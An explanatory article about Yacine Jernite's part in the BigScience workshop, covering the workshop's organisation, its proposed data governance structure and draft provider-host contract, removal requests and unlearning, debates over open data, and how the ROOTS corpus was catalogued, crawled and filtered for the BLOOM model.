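# Yacine Jernite and data governance in the BigScience workshop

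## What was BigScience, and what was Yacine Jernite's part in it?

BigScience was an open research workshop that ran from May 2021 to May 2022, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. Its participants built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text and code in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, and used it to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BLOOM came out in July 2022. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, coordinated the workshop's data work and co-led the group that designed rules for who may hold, use and withdraw the text.

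A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. During training, as an interviewee told CNRS News, the network takes the first word of a sentence and tries to predict the second, then the third, and each wrong guess leads to a correction of its weights. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the paper that describes the model, write the probability of a whole text as the product of such predictions:

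$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each $x_t$ is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Models of this kind can handle tasks that nobody trained them for, and they tend to do better as the model and its text collection grow, so the collections have grown fast. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, compare BERT, an earlier model trained on 3.3 billion words, with Chinchilla, which was trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens.

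Developers find text on that scale mostly on the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The people who wrote the pages have seldom agreed to this use. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) points out that web crawling has no mechanism for informed consent beyond each site's terms and conditions, which users rarely read. Writers and publishers may hold copyright in the text, which may also contain other people's names, addresses or health details. The web is also a skewed sample of what people say and write. Wikipedia's topics and contributors lean heavily towards some groups and regions, Common Crawl contains hate speech and a disproportionate amount of sexually explicit material, and people without internet access are barely represented in either. Most large models before BLOOM were trained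 mainly on English.

### From a supercomputer grant to a workshop

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are French public bodies; GENCI built the supercomputer Jean Zay, and IDRIS, the national computing centre, runs it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, recall that the talks began with what a cluster of nearly 2,700 graphics processors could offer AI research and quickly settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Private companies were training most models of that size, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. According to Le Scao and colleagues, the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China at the time was EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective.

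Much of what follows relies on Akiki and colleagues' case study. It is fairly frank about what went badly, but only insiders worked on it, including Wolf and Jernite, who is its last author.

Jernite joined the project before it had a name or any computing time. According to BigScience's *Short history*, Jernite and Victor Sanh were among the Hugging Face scientists who entered the talks early and helped prepare the February 2021 grant application. The application was for five million hours on Jean Zay and listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. The founding members were French laboratories, start-ups and larger companies, which then invited researchers from abroad. Once more than 200 people had joined, the organisers decided to run the project as a one-year research workshop, which they considered the most inclusive and flexible format.

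BigScience opened on 28 April 2021 and held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022, so the usual dates of May 2021 to May 2022 are slightly rounded. BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021* records two identical two-hour online sessions, timed for different parts of the world. The closing workshop took place partly in person, at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Some groups continued after it, and BLOOM, whose training took three and a half months, followed in early July.

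### Jernite's posts

BigScience divided its work among self-organised working groups, each with its own chairs. Some clusters of groups also had an area chair. BigScience's working-group document, a shared file to which participants added their own names, lists Jernite as area chair for dataset creation, which covered five groups.

| Group | Task | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Data Governance and Archival Strategies | Ownership and management of the dataset; legal and social consequences of data choices | Yacine Jernite, Huu Nguyen, Margaret Mitchell |
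| Legal and Ethical Scholarship | Legal questions that bear on data governance | Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli, Somaieh Nikpoor, David Lansky |
| Privacy | Personal information in datasets and models | Anima Shukla, Suhas Pai, Huu Nguyen, Hessie Jones, Jenny Chim |
| Data Sourcing and Representativeness | Choice of languages; search for diverse texts | Angelina McMillan-Major, Pedro Ortiz Suárez, Zeerak Talat |
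| Data Tooling | Software to gather, clean and store text | Albert Villanova, Sampo Pyysalo, Filip Ginter |

These names come from the document's table of contents, where Talat appears as Zeerak Waseem. The governance group's entry further down lists only Jernite and Mitchell as chairs. According to a note in the same file, the chairs were changing, so Nguyen probably joined or left during the year. Jernite chaired one of the five groups and coordinated the whole area. McMillan-Major, Ortiz Suárez and Talat led the search for texts.

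Chairs coordinated their group's work and organised its decisions. They wrote regular summaries for everyone else, met the other chairs, kept the introductory material for newcomers up to date and enforced the code of conduct. If nobody else was active in a group, its chairs had to produce a bare-bones version of the task themselves. The document's example is a dataset group gathering Common Crawl text. A chair of a data group had therefore accepted, at least on paper, that if the careful approach found no volunteers, the model would get its text from Common Crawl, the source whose defects had prompted the effort.

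People mostly volunteered to be chairs. The existing chairs had a say in adding new ones, the organising group voted when necessary, and Wolf in particular could ask someone to step down. The document included a warning to candidates about "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

Jernite is also listed as a member of the organising group, the other four data groups and most of the modelling groups. This is weak evidence of work done, because people could join a group just by typing their names. The author lists of the workshop's papers are better evidence. The data governance paper has 21 authors, with Jernite first and Mitchell last. The paper about the catalogue, BigScience's public database of possible text sources, has McMillan-Major first and Jernite last. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) also has Jernite last, and five other people share first place.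 In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest part of a study and the last has usually supervised it. If that custom holds here, Jernite led the governance proposal and oversaw the work on the catalogue and the corpus.

The BLOOM paper (Le Scao et al.) groups its several hundred authors by contribution. Jernite is one of 35 "major contributors", defined as people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who spent more than a fifth of their time on the workshop. He is also listed under dataset, broader impacts and organisation. Hugging Face's team page lists his role as "co-organizer and data area chair".

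According to the biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, Jernite earned a doctorate at New York University (2012–2018) on language modelling and medical uses of machine learning. They then spent two years at Meta's AI laboratory in New York, working on automatic summarisation and question answering, before joining Hugging Face. They now head its Machine Learning and Society team, which works on the social and regulatory context of AI systems and datasets.

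### How participants made decisions

The organisers started with 10 proposed working groups, which reflected the interests of the people already involved, and let participants add more. By the end there were 30. Some, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, had little to do with BLOOM, because the organisers wanted people to gain something for their own research as well as contribute their skills.

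Anyone could read the working documents in a shared online folder, and each group's members could edit their group's documents. Participants talked on Hugging Face's company chat system, in comments on the documents and on the code-hosting site GitHub. Chairs met by video every two weeks, all participants received a newsletter, and there were six project-wide events. The organisers prioritised written communication so that people in distant time zones could take part equally. This only partly worked. Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings, though hard to arrange across continents, were still the best way to convey anything subtle.

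The workshop relied on consensus to make decisions, which Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) distinguish from unanimity in *Social Context of LLMs*. Participants kept talking until they had addressed all the major objections, but some could still disagree at the end. They often struggled to agree on timetables that affected several groups. In a few cases they gave up on agreement and asked one of the core organisers to decide.

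The workshop was open in that outsiders could read, object and lead groups, but its consensus process also depended on Hugging Face more than the word "consensus" suggests. When bottom-up work ran up against a fixed deadline, the company often kept it on schedule by assigning its own staff or resources. Two Hugging Face employees, one of them full-time, managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

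The organisers approached people outside their own networks while the project's goals were still unsettled. They listed grassroots organisations, advocacy groups concerned with the internet and equity, national libraries, and universities with at least one specialist in language technology. They chose these for geographical spread and for knowledge of fields such as sociolinguistics and technology regulation. Most of those they contacted agreed to a video call, and many who could not join suggested a colleague. The organisers started early because a group that joins after the plan is fixed can supply data but has little say over the plan. They were worried about "helicopter research", in which a few rich institutions build resources for other people's languages and keep the direction and ownership to themselves.

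The working-group document limited participation in BigScience to researchers with an academic or industrial affiliation and people whose professional expertise was relevant to the project's social side. It also stated that the project was not a good place for beginners to learn about AI or find a mentor.

To hold such a mixed group together, participants wrote an ethical charter over months of fortnightly discussion. Its core values are inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis say they found Western traditions such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics a poor fit because each works towards a single definition of what is valuable. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people look for a balance between different and even conflicting values. The charter treats its core values as ends in themselves and pairs them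 with instrumental values that participants could replace if they found better means. Work across disciplines, for example, is a means to inclusivity. Members had the right to object to any value they disagreed with.

It was hard to get people to help draft the charter. Interest grew once there was a first draft to discuss. The organisers presented the final version to participants in a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debate but left them little room for nuance. The charter was meant to guide other documents, including the licence for BLOOM and the plans for data governance. Its wording was broad, so each group had to decide what a value such as openness required of it.

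In January 2022 the legal group held a week-long event with New York University's law faculty, where graduate law students from around the world answered questions that had come up in the workshop. They covered topics such as copyright, privacy and exceptions for research across nine jurisdictions, and compiled the answers into a handbook for people who work with language data.

### How international was it?

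BigScience is usually described as having more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. This figure appears in the data governance paper and in *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022), the first post in the series that also describes the charter. The charter gives an earlier count of over 900 researchers from 50 countries.

More than 1,200 people registered and received access to the workshop's channels. Akiki and colleagues could later trace a direct contribution to something BigScience released for 365 of them, about three in ten. The 308 contributors whose country of residence they could establish lived in 38 countries.

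The two country counts can both be right, because they cover different people. Everyone who joined became an "advisor" by default, which required little more than reading a newsletter every two weeks and offering comments, so a count based on membership includes many people who did almost nothing. The smaller count, 38, goes by residence, so a Kenyan researcher in Paris is counted under France. It also misses anyone who changed a decision in a meeting or a comment thread but has no visible contribution to the released work. Still, 38 is the better number for describing who built ROOTS and BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues blur the distinction by giving 38 countries for all participants, shortly after citing 1,200 registrations.

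A tally of countries also doesn't show how the contributors were distributed, because a country with one contributor counts as much as the United States, which had the largest group. Akiki and colleagues name 29 countries and territories in their text, but the list must be incomplete because it omits the United States. The African countries on it are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana.

At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed the participants and got 24 replies, or about 2 percent of those who had registered. The respondents were positive about the workshop overall and about communication within their own groups, but rated communication between groups much lower. People who had joined late found the many channels and groups hard to navigate, and some respondents criticised the dominance of English in a project meant to produce a multilingual model. Most respondents had a background in computer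 science and had worked mainly with other computer scientists, although the workshop had also recruited lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Most took part without pay. Asked what they would change, they mostly wanted more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier.

The questionnaire at the end of the project drew 24 replies. Almost 70 percent of respondents, or 16 or 17 people, said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody refused. People who had stopped taking part were presumably the least likely to reply, so the praise deserves less weight than the complaints, which came from people who had stayed and on the whole liked the project.

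## How was the training data supposed to be governed?

Language researchers already had several ways to store and share text when BigScience began. The governance group concluded that none gave the people behind the text a lasting say over it. Jernite and colleagues described this problem and proposed a remedy in the group's 2022 paper.

Central archives such as the Linguistic Data Consortium keep collections and supply every member with the same version. This is good for science because two laboratories that test their systems on OntoNotes, a popular annotated collection, know that they used identical text. But the archive alone decides how to share the data, and the people who wrote the text or appear in it usually can't see or contest those decisions.

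Public repositories, such as Hugging Face's dataset hub, accept uploads from anyone. Uploaders have to work out whether sharing the data is legal, often without the money or expertise, and the site can do little to enforce the rules. Three of the paper's authors worked for Hugging Face, so this is partly a criticism of their employer's product.

Other researchers rebuild datasets that companies keep private. OpenWebText, for example, imitates the training text of OpenAI's GPT-2. Outsiders can inspect the rebuilt versions, but anyone can also download a copy, and after that nobody can reliably remove a person's data. Unredacted copies may circulate for years.

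The nearest working comparison was Wikimedia, the family of volunteer projects that includes Wikipedia. Its contributors correspond to the rights-holders in the proposed design, and the Wikimedia Foundation to the coordinating body. Wikimedia has to deal with conflicting national laws, such as those on whether photographs of public buildings can be published freely. Its editors write their own policies and keep arguing over them, and volunteers have built many of the tools they need. Jernite and colleagues also see a drawback in the content licences, which limit contributors' control over later uses. This is a problem for Indigenous communities who fear that others will exploit their knowledge. The comparison is weakest on deletion, because Wikimedia publishes downloadable copies of its content and so offers no example of calling data back, which the BigScience design depends on.

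### How the group wrote its values

The group wanted to agree on a set of values early on, to help it set priorities and settle disagreements as more people joined. It started with its own planning documents, in which three co-leads had written most of the text and others had added comments. A co-lead put the documents in chronological order, highlighted each explicitly named value, such as geographical diversity, and added a provisional label wherever a value was only implied.

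About 10 people then discussed the labels in meetings and drafted definitions live. Once they agreed on a meaning, they argued about the right name for it. A note about not portraying some populations reductively, for example, became "inclusion" and later "representativeness". The group eventually grew to more than 50 people, some much more active than others. The paper lists eight values:

| Value | Meaning |
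|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone has equal access to cultural resources and can use language technology without meeting prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities control whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | People control who can see information that identifies them |
| Just rewards | People and communities share in the benefits that others draw from their language and data |
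| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local understandings of the values come first in local decisions |
| Participation | The parties can revise the values as their needs change |
| Beneficence | "Do no harm" qualifies everything above |

An earlier outline, BigScience's *Data Governance*, lists only five values and omits local knowledge, participation and just rewards. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia were prominent among those who warned that fully open data could be exploitative and pressed for a fair share of the benefits.

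Jernite and colleagues worried about their own influence over the standard, since people who write a standard will put their own interests ahead of needs that are more urgent for others. They compared their list with United Nations human rights documents and found support for non-discrimination, privacy and just rewards. But they didn't consider those documents neutral, because ideas of human rights differ across the world. The documents also deal mainly with individuals and states, whereas language data also passes between communities and companies. Partly for these reasons, they added local knowledge and participation.

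These additions allow latecomers to change the values, but earlier participants still have an advantage. The 40 or so people who joined later were introduced to an existing list, and amending a list is harder than helping to write it.

### Six roles, and the path of a text

The proposed structure has six kinds of actor, and one organisation can play several roles. Rights-holders have a legal claim on a text. For example, a newspaper owns its articles, and a social media user may have privacy rights over a post. Providers bring text into the structure. Hosts store it, decide what to accept and control access. Modelers apply to a host for data they can use to train or study models. Data helpers are lawyers, legal scholars and advocacy groups such as Data 4 Black Lives, who advise on the law and speak for people affected by the technology. The sixth actor is the Data Stewardship Organization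 (DSO), where the others meet.

Text moves from rights-holder to provider to host to modeler. Each party must pass on every condition it received, together with any of its own, which Jernite and colleagues call contractual flow-down. A contract between the provider and the host covers how the host may serve the data and who has rights over products made from it. A second contract, between the host and the modeler, sets out the permitted uses and bans further sharing.

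Hosts were meant to be close to their providers, both geographically and culturally. A host in the same country works under the same law, so it is likely to agree with a person requesting a removal about what counts as a valid request. This avoids relying on one region's privacy law in another region, where it may not be enforceable. In a June 2022 blog post, Jernite and colleagues add that a nearby host can better judge whether a proposed use fits what the provider intended. The group therefore wanted hosts in many parts of the world.

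Modelers may not pass on copies, because otherwise a text could survive elsewhere after its host deleted it. They may also have to replace their copy with the host's current version at fixed intervals. This removes texts that the host has deleted or whose licence has expired. The paper doesn't specify the interval.

BigScience's *Data Governance Information for Data Custodians*, slides for prospective providers and hosts, goes further and rules out direct downloads by individuals. But the arrangement has a large gap, because providers and hosts remain free to do what they like with the same text outside the structure. A newspaper could supply its archive under tight conditions and keep the same articles on its public website.

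The DSO signs none of these contracts. It provides a standard licence for providers who can't afford a lawyer and accepts custom licences from those who want their own, such as a Māori licence that reflects a community's view of its data. When a host combines text from many providers, the licence conditions may conflict, so the DSO keeps a classification of licences with rules for combining them. It also stores shared software and documentation and gives the parties a place to negotiate. Because it isn't a party to the contracts, it would have no power under them to make a host delete a text or to pursue a modeler who leaked one. The hosts and providers, including those with the fewest resources, have to enforce the contracts themselves.

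### Following one removal request

Contestation, the right to demand removal, depends on both rules and software. The rules define a legitimate request under local law and custom, and the software has to find the text and delete it. The earlier outline listed the procedure as an open question. The 2022 paper makes hosts responsible for honouring requests but sets no deadline and describes no appeal.

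In this invented example, a regional newspaper in Brittany supplies its archive to a university library in Rennes. The newspaper is both rights-holder and provider, and the library is the host. The newspaper allows research use only. The library adds a ban on redistribution and requires modelers to refresh their copies every six months. In January a laboratory in Lyon accepts these terms and receives the text, and by April it has trained a model.

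In May a woman finds a 1998 article in the collection that names her in connection with a theft. She writes to the library, whose staff consult a lawyer from the DSO's network, decide that her request is legitimate and delete the article. In July the laboratory's six months are up, so it fetches the current version of the collection and destroys the old one. The article is now gone from both places, but the laboratory kept it for two months after her request, the newspaper may still have it online, and the model hasn't changed.

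The two-month delay would be hard to defend in France. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, explains in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, whoever controls a dataset must tell each recipient about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL also recommends contractually requiring recipients to carry out erasures and logging who accessed what. A BigScience-style host would be well placed to comply. The library knows that the laboratory has a copy and could notify it the same day, whereas the publisher of a freely downloadable dataset often doesn't know who has one.

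### What the draft contract allowed

The paper's appendix contains version 0.1 of a contract between provider and host, which the DSO could offer as its standard form. The Hugging Face account yjernite (2022) uploaded a copy on 25 May, two days before the closing workshop.

A form at the end lets the provider choose what the host may do with the data. Under the restricted option, the host can't make the data public, but the provider can tick boxes that allow it to share the data in particular ways:

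- with users who sign a promise not to pass it on;
- through a system that checks users' identity and keeps their copies up to date;
- after changes such as anonymisation.

Under the public option, the host may publish the data under a licence the provider chooses. The choices include several Creative Commons licences, which let anyone copy and share the text, at least for non-commercial purposes. A provider who picks one of these gives up most of the control that the structure is meant to protect, and the host can then respond to a removal request only by deleting the data from its own servers.

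The provider can also restrict what the data is used for. One box requires modelers to release their models and results openly. Another requires a RAIL licence, which forbids certain harmful uses of a model. Two more require "value alignment", which either the host judges or modelers confirm by clicking through a form.

The contract's termination clauses are hard to reconcile. The provider grants the host an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence, yet either side may leave if it gives reasons and 60 days' notice and lets the other propose new terms. After termination, both sides have 14 days to stop using the data and must then delete it, along with any processed versions. The most likely reading is that the provider can't withdraw the licence on its own but the licence lapses with the contract, since it isn't on the list of clauses that survive termination. A host that wanted to keep the data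 could still cite the word "irrevocable".

The draft has other flaws. Taken literally, the deletion clause also applies to the provider, so a newspaper that left the agreement would have to destroy its own archive. The list of surviving clauses refers to a section on governing law that doesn't exist, which is a serious omission because the design relies on hosts and providers sharing a legal system. Disputes go first to an out-of-court procedure run by the BigScience community, whose workshop was about to end. The separately posted copy, BigScience's *DATA PROVIDER-HOST AGREEMENT*, suggests an extra clause that would let either side go to court after six months of failed negotiation.

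The contract also has no procedure for an individual's removal request. The host promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data before using a dataset, and each side must warn the other about suspected infringements of intellectual property. The woman in the example isn't a party to the contract, so she would have to rely on data protection law.

### What happens to a model that already exists

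Termination doesn't affect "Derived Work" already completed or created. The draft defines Derived Work as any artifact made with the data, which includes a trained model. Even if the newspaper ended its contract and the library deleted the whole archive, this contract wouldn't stop the laboratory from using and distributing its model.

The exemption exists because, without it, any one of hundreds of providers could force the developers to discard months of supercomputer time. But it also means that providers largely lose control over their texts once training ends, so anyone who wants to keep a text out of a model has to object before then.

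Deleting a text from a dataset doesn't take its influence out of a model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a strict definition of what would. Call the full training set $D$ and the texts to forget $F$. Training involves chance, so a given dataset leads to a range of possible models, some likelier than others. Exact unlearning requires

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Theta_{D \setminus F}\big)$$

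where $\Theta_D$ is a model trained on everything, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is a model trained from scratch without $F$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible models. After unlearning, in other words, the model must be statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the texts. Yoon and colleagues consider this rarely attainable for large models. Many methods that go by the name of unlearning merely stop a model from producing the text, and a rephrased question or a little further training can often bring it back.

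The woman could still have a claim against the laboratory. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* warns that large language models may contain personal data, in which case the law also protects the data inside the model. A newspaper and a library can't sign away her rights by contract. CNIL's 2024 guidance asks developers to consider retraining where this isn't disproportionate, and lets them retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL's final recommendations require filters or other measures on the system's output, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*.

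Jernite and colleagues knew that models can memorise personal details and wanted hosts to reduce that risk when they share data. Their design has no remedy for a model that has already memorised such details.

### Does reproducible research need open data?

The BigScience design restricts access to much of its data, although many machine learning researchers regard open data as part of good science. Jernite and colleagues defended this choice in a June 2022 blog post, writing that they "do not equate inclusive or reproducible research with open data". They argued that using only text that anyone may copy excludes communities that want to take part without giving up control of their data, and that the resulting models reflect this exclusion. In their view, researchers can still check each other's work if hosts publish standardised summaries and visualisations of the data and grant access for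 specific investigations.

Some communities do want this kind of control. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) cites cases in which Indigenous communities asked others not to digitise their language and culture, so acting responsibly towards a community can even mean leaving its language out. If all training data had to be open, such communities would have to either release their data in full or have none of it included.

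The law is another obstacle to releasing training data openly. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, a newsletter article that grew largely out of a conversation with Jernite and three other researchers, points out that redistributing copyrighted or personal text can be illegal. If the definition of open-source AI required releasing all training data, developers might have to break the law to meet it.

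The opposing case is that researchers can't answer some questions without the data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that access to a model's weights is enough for many evaluations and comparisons. But researchers who want to know how training text shapes a model's behaviour often need the text as well. They also need to know whether the text included the test questions, because if it did, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. *Instella* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, makes a similar complaint about models released without their data.

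Gated access meets part of this objection. Once the host admits a researcher, they can search the collection for test questions just as well as if it were open. But the host can't promise that the text will stay the same. Once the Rennes library deletes the 1998 article, nobody can properly obtain the original collection again. A commenter in the forum thread *On the current definition of Open Source AI* holds that developers must release all the data, and even the random values used in training, so that others can rebuild an exact copy of the model.

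Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, concede that a rolling opt-out is incompatible with a verifiably identical dataset. Their own standard for a replicable dataset requires only that an outsider can produce a substantially similar one. That seems sufficient for most purposes. One missing article in a collection the size of ROOTS will rarely change a result, and web datasets lose items anyway as links break. Large or one-sided withdrawals matter more, so hosts would need to document what they remove.

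Control over access is a more serious problem than exact copies. Hosts are meant to grant access to projects that fit the goals and values of the rights-holders, and the draft contract lets a provider leave that judgement to the host. A host could turn away a researcher who suspects that its collection is full of libel or hate speech, whereas anyone can inspect open data without asking permission. The design includes no way to appeal a refusal, and summaries produced by the host are a poor substitute for access.

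Later proposals mostly favour a mixture of open release and restricted access. Baack and colleagues, who wrote up a meeting of 30 open-data specialists, support open release for public-domain text but accept restrictions on smaller, more personal collections, such as recordings of living singers. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, proposes a "data commons" that includes restricted data under trusts and cooperatives. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) accepts both broad release and controlled access, and gives ROOTS as an example of controlled access. The BigScience draft contract already allowed both, because each provider could choose between restricted and public release.

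## How was the training text found, chosen and documented?

BigScience volunteers began filling in the catalogue of possible sources in the autumn of 2021, before anyone collected the text. Akiki and colleagues concede that the groups should have understood governance well first, then searched for sources, then prepared the text. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the corpus had a deadline and the groups did as much of this work as they could in parallel.

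### What volunteers had to report

The data sourcing group wanted the text in each language to cover its dialects and the regions where people use it. It started with 13 target language groups: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Indic languages, Indonesian, Niger-Congo languages (a family that includes Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu), Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese and programming languages.

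The working groups came up with almost 40 items of information they needed about each source. When they tried out the form on the newspaper *Le Monde* and other examples, they found that some questions made no sense for some kinds of source. They therefore made three versions:

- A primary source is a single source of text or speech, such as a newspaper, a radio station or a collection of books.
- A processed dataset is one that researchers have already prepared for language technology.
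- A language organisation or advocate is a body or person that holds or works on language material.

Every entry needed contact details for a custodian (whoever owns or manages the material) so that the workshop could ask for permission. Volunteers also had to report the licence. If they couldn't find one, they judged as best they could whether training a model on the text would respect the wishes of its creators and custodians. For a processed dataset, they also reported the licence of the underlying text, because researchers sometimes publish a dataset on terms that its original sources don't allow.

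The form divided personal information into three categories: general (such as names and email addresses), numeric (such as phone and health plan numbers) and sensitive (such as religion, health and political opinions). The default answer was that a source contained personal information, which was sensible because a volunteer can't read a newspaper's whole archive to check. Anyone who disagreed had to give a reason, and the form offered two ready-made ones: that the text was fiction, or that it was general knowledge not written by or about private persons.

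### Forty-one contributors

Volunteers filled in much of the catalogue at online hackathons of one to six hours, held between October and December 2021. BigScience ran some of them with Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and with the groups Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI. Other sessions covered Basque, English in the Americas and Europe, and English in the Indo-Pacific. The organisers encouraged participants to list anything useful for their own work, even if it didn't suit BLOOM.

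Forty-one people submitted entries, fewer than the organisers had hoped. Only 11 answered the follow-up survey, four of them in Spain. Most had heard about the events through BigScience or its partners, and just two through social media, so the public advertising seems to have brought in few outsiders. Six respondents added sources only in languages they knew well, but three added sources that covered almost all the target languages, most of which they didn't know. This doesn't fit well with a method that relies on speakers' knowledge, though 11 replies are too few to tell how common it was.

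McMillan-Major and colleagues analysed the catalogue as it stood on 14 December 2021. It had 192 entries: 98 primary sources, 64 processed datasets and 30 organisations. The first location given was in Asia for 61 entries, Europe for 46, Africa for 18, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 17. English appeared in 60 entries, Spanish in 36, Basque in 23 and Chinese in only 20. Basque had its own hackathon, and three of the 11 survey respondents lived in the Basque Country.

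The regional approach worked better for some languages than others. Spanish entries had more Latin American locations (15) than European ones (11). Portuguese entries had five European locations and only two in Latin America, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Another 11 Portuguese entries were tagged "world-wide", which gives little information about whose Portuguese they contain.

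Volunteers also left many of the questions unanswered. Of the 192 entries, 71 (37 percent) had no licence information. About 44 percent of entries contained personal information, another 9 percent contained only authors' names, and 13 percent had none. The answer was unclear or missing for the rest. Survey respondents said they had trouble working out who the custodian was, how much text there was and what its licence allowed.

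McMillan-Major and colleagues also acknowledge that the catalogue covered a small fraction of the world's languages, omitted some of the most widely spoken, had no explicit measure of a source's quality, and recorded dialects too loosely to count reliably. They recommend dividing the work into smaller tasks and working more closely with libraries and archives, which already describe collections as part of their job.

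### From a list of sources to a collection of text

The list grew to 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Participants also drew on Masader, a list of Arabic datasets that BigScience members had compiled earlier. At another open hackathon, they began downloading the material and converting it to a common format. Albert Villanova del Moral led this work, and Christopher Akiki added more than a hundred datasets. According to Laurençon and colleagues' contribution list, Jernite set the project's main goals, advised on collection and filtering, and contributed sourcing tools and early cleaning scripts.

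The workshop had no money for licence fees, but it asked some providers, including *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text.

The team handled websites separately. Of the 252 catalogue entries, 192 had a homepage (the same number as the December total, apparently by coincidence). Participants proposed another 456 sites to improve geographical coverage. After removing duplicates, the team had 614 web domains.

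The team took these sites' pages from 18 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 and 2021 rather than visiting the sites itself, a method it called pseudo-crawling. Laurençon and colleagues don't explain this choice, but the archive had practical advantages. Its index records the file and position of each stored page, so the team could look up a domain and download only the pages it needed. A new crawl would have needed its own software and had to run slowly enough not to overload the sites, which is hard to do on a deadline.

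The drawback was that the team could only get what Common Crawl had saved. The index had no match for 48 domains. The team kept only ordinary web pages and dropped PDFs and other formats, which eliminated another 27:

$$614 - 48 - 27 = 539$$

Many of these 539 domains had little usable text. The team removed menus, repetitive pages and pages whose language it couldn't identify with confidence, then dropped every domain with less than 2 megabytes left. 147 datasets remained, although the paper's breakdown by language adds up to 157.

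The cleaning could easily delete useful text. One rule deleted lines that appeared on several pages of a site, since these are usually menus or advertisements. On one site, it deleted most of the articles because the site had changed its web addresses between snapshots, so the same article appeared under several addresses. The team noticed the problem in a visualisation tool that showed what each rule removed. After the team added a step to remove these duplicate addresses first, the dataset grew from 7 to 134 megabytes.

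According to the breakdown by language, the pseudo-crawled sites provided about 39 gigabytes, or 2.4 percent of ROOTS. Spanish accounts for 108 of the 157 domains in that breakdown and 29 of the 39 gigabytes. Those 29 gigabytes make up about a sixth of the Spanish text in ROOTS.

The websites, other catalogued sources and code made up 517 datasets, of which 485 still contained text after cleaning. Another 13 datasets, one for each language taken from OSCAR, brought the total in ROOTS to 498.

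### Why the workshop still used a web crawl

The chosen sources make up 62 percent of ROOTS by size. The other 38 percent comes from a version of OSCAR based on Common Crawl's February 2021 snapshot. BigScience had set out to avoid this kind of text, and Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for including it.

The workshop included text from Common Crawl for two reasons. Earlier large models had relied heavily on it, so a model trained without it might have been too different for researchers to compare fairly. The other chosen sources also fell about a third short of the text needed to make good use of the computing budget.

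The shortage of text seems a stronger reason for using OSCAR than comparability with other models. BLOOM's mixture of languages would have made close comparisons with mostly English models difficult even without OSCAR. But the workshop did need hundreds of gigabytes more text, and had little time to find it elsewhere. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that using Common Crawl conflicted with the project's values of consent and privacy, because it's nearly impossible to identify the people who wrote the pages and ask their permission.

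The share of ROOTS that came from web crawls is higher than 38 percent, because some of the chosen sources were also built from crawled pages. Much of the Chinese text among them comes from WuDao, a web-based corpus that Laurençon and colleagues say raises similar concerns. The only source they list for Nepali is another collection extracted from Common Crawl. These datasets count as chosen because someone selected and described each collection as a whole, although the individual pages were not selected.

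### How native speakers set the filters

Raw web text contains spam, pornographic advertising and pages generated to attract search engines. The team wanted text "written by humans for humans" and tried not to judge its subject or grammar. It measured each OSCAR document in several ways, including:

- how often it repeated characters or phrases;
- how many symbols it contained;
- how many common function words it had, such as "the" and "of" in English, since machine-generated pages often have few;
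- how many words it had from a list associated with pornography;
- how badly a small model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles predicted it.

The measure of character repetition shows how these worked. The program counts every sequence of $n$ characters in a document and orders the counts from largest to smallest, $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_N$, where $N$ is the number of different sequences. The score is

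$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}, \qquad k = \lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor$$

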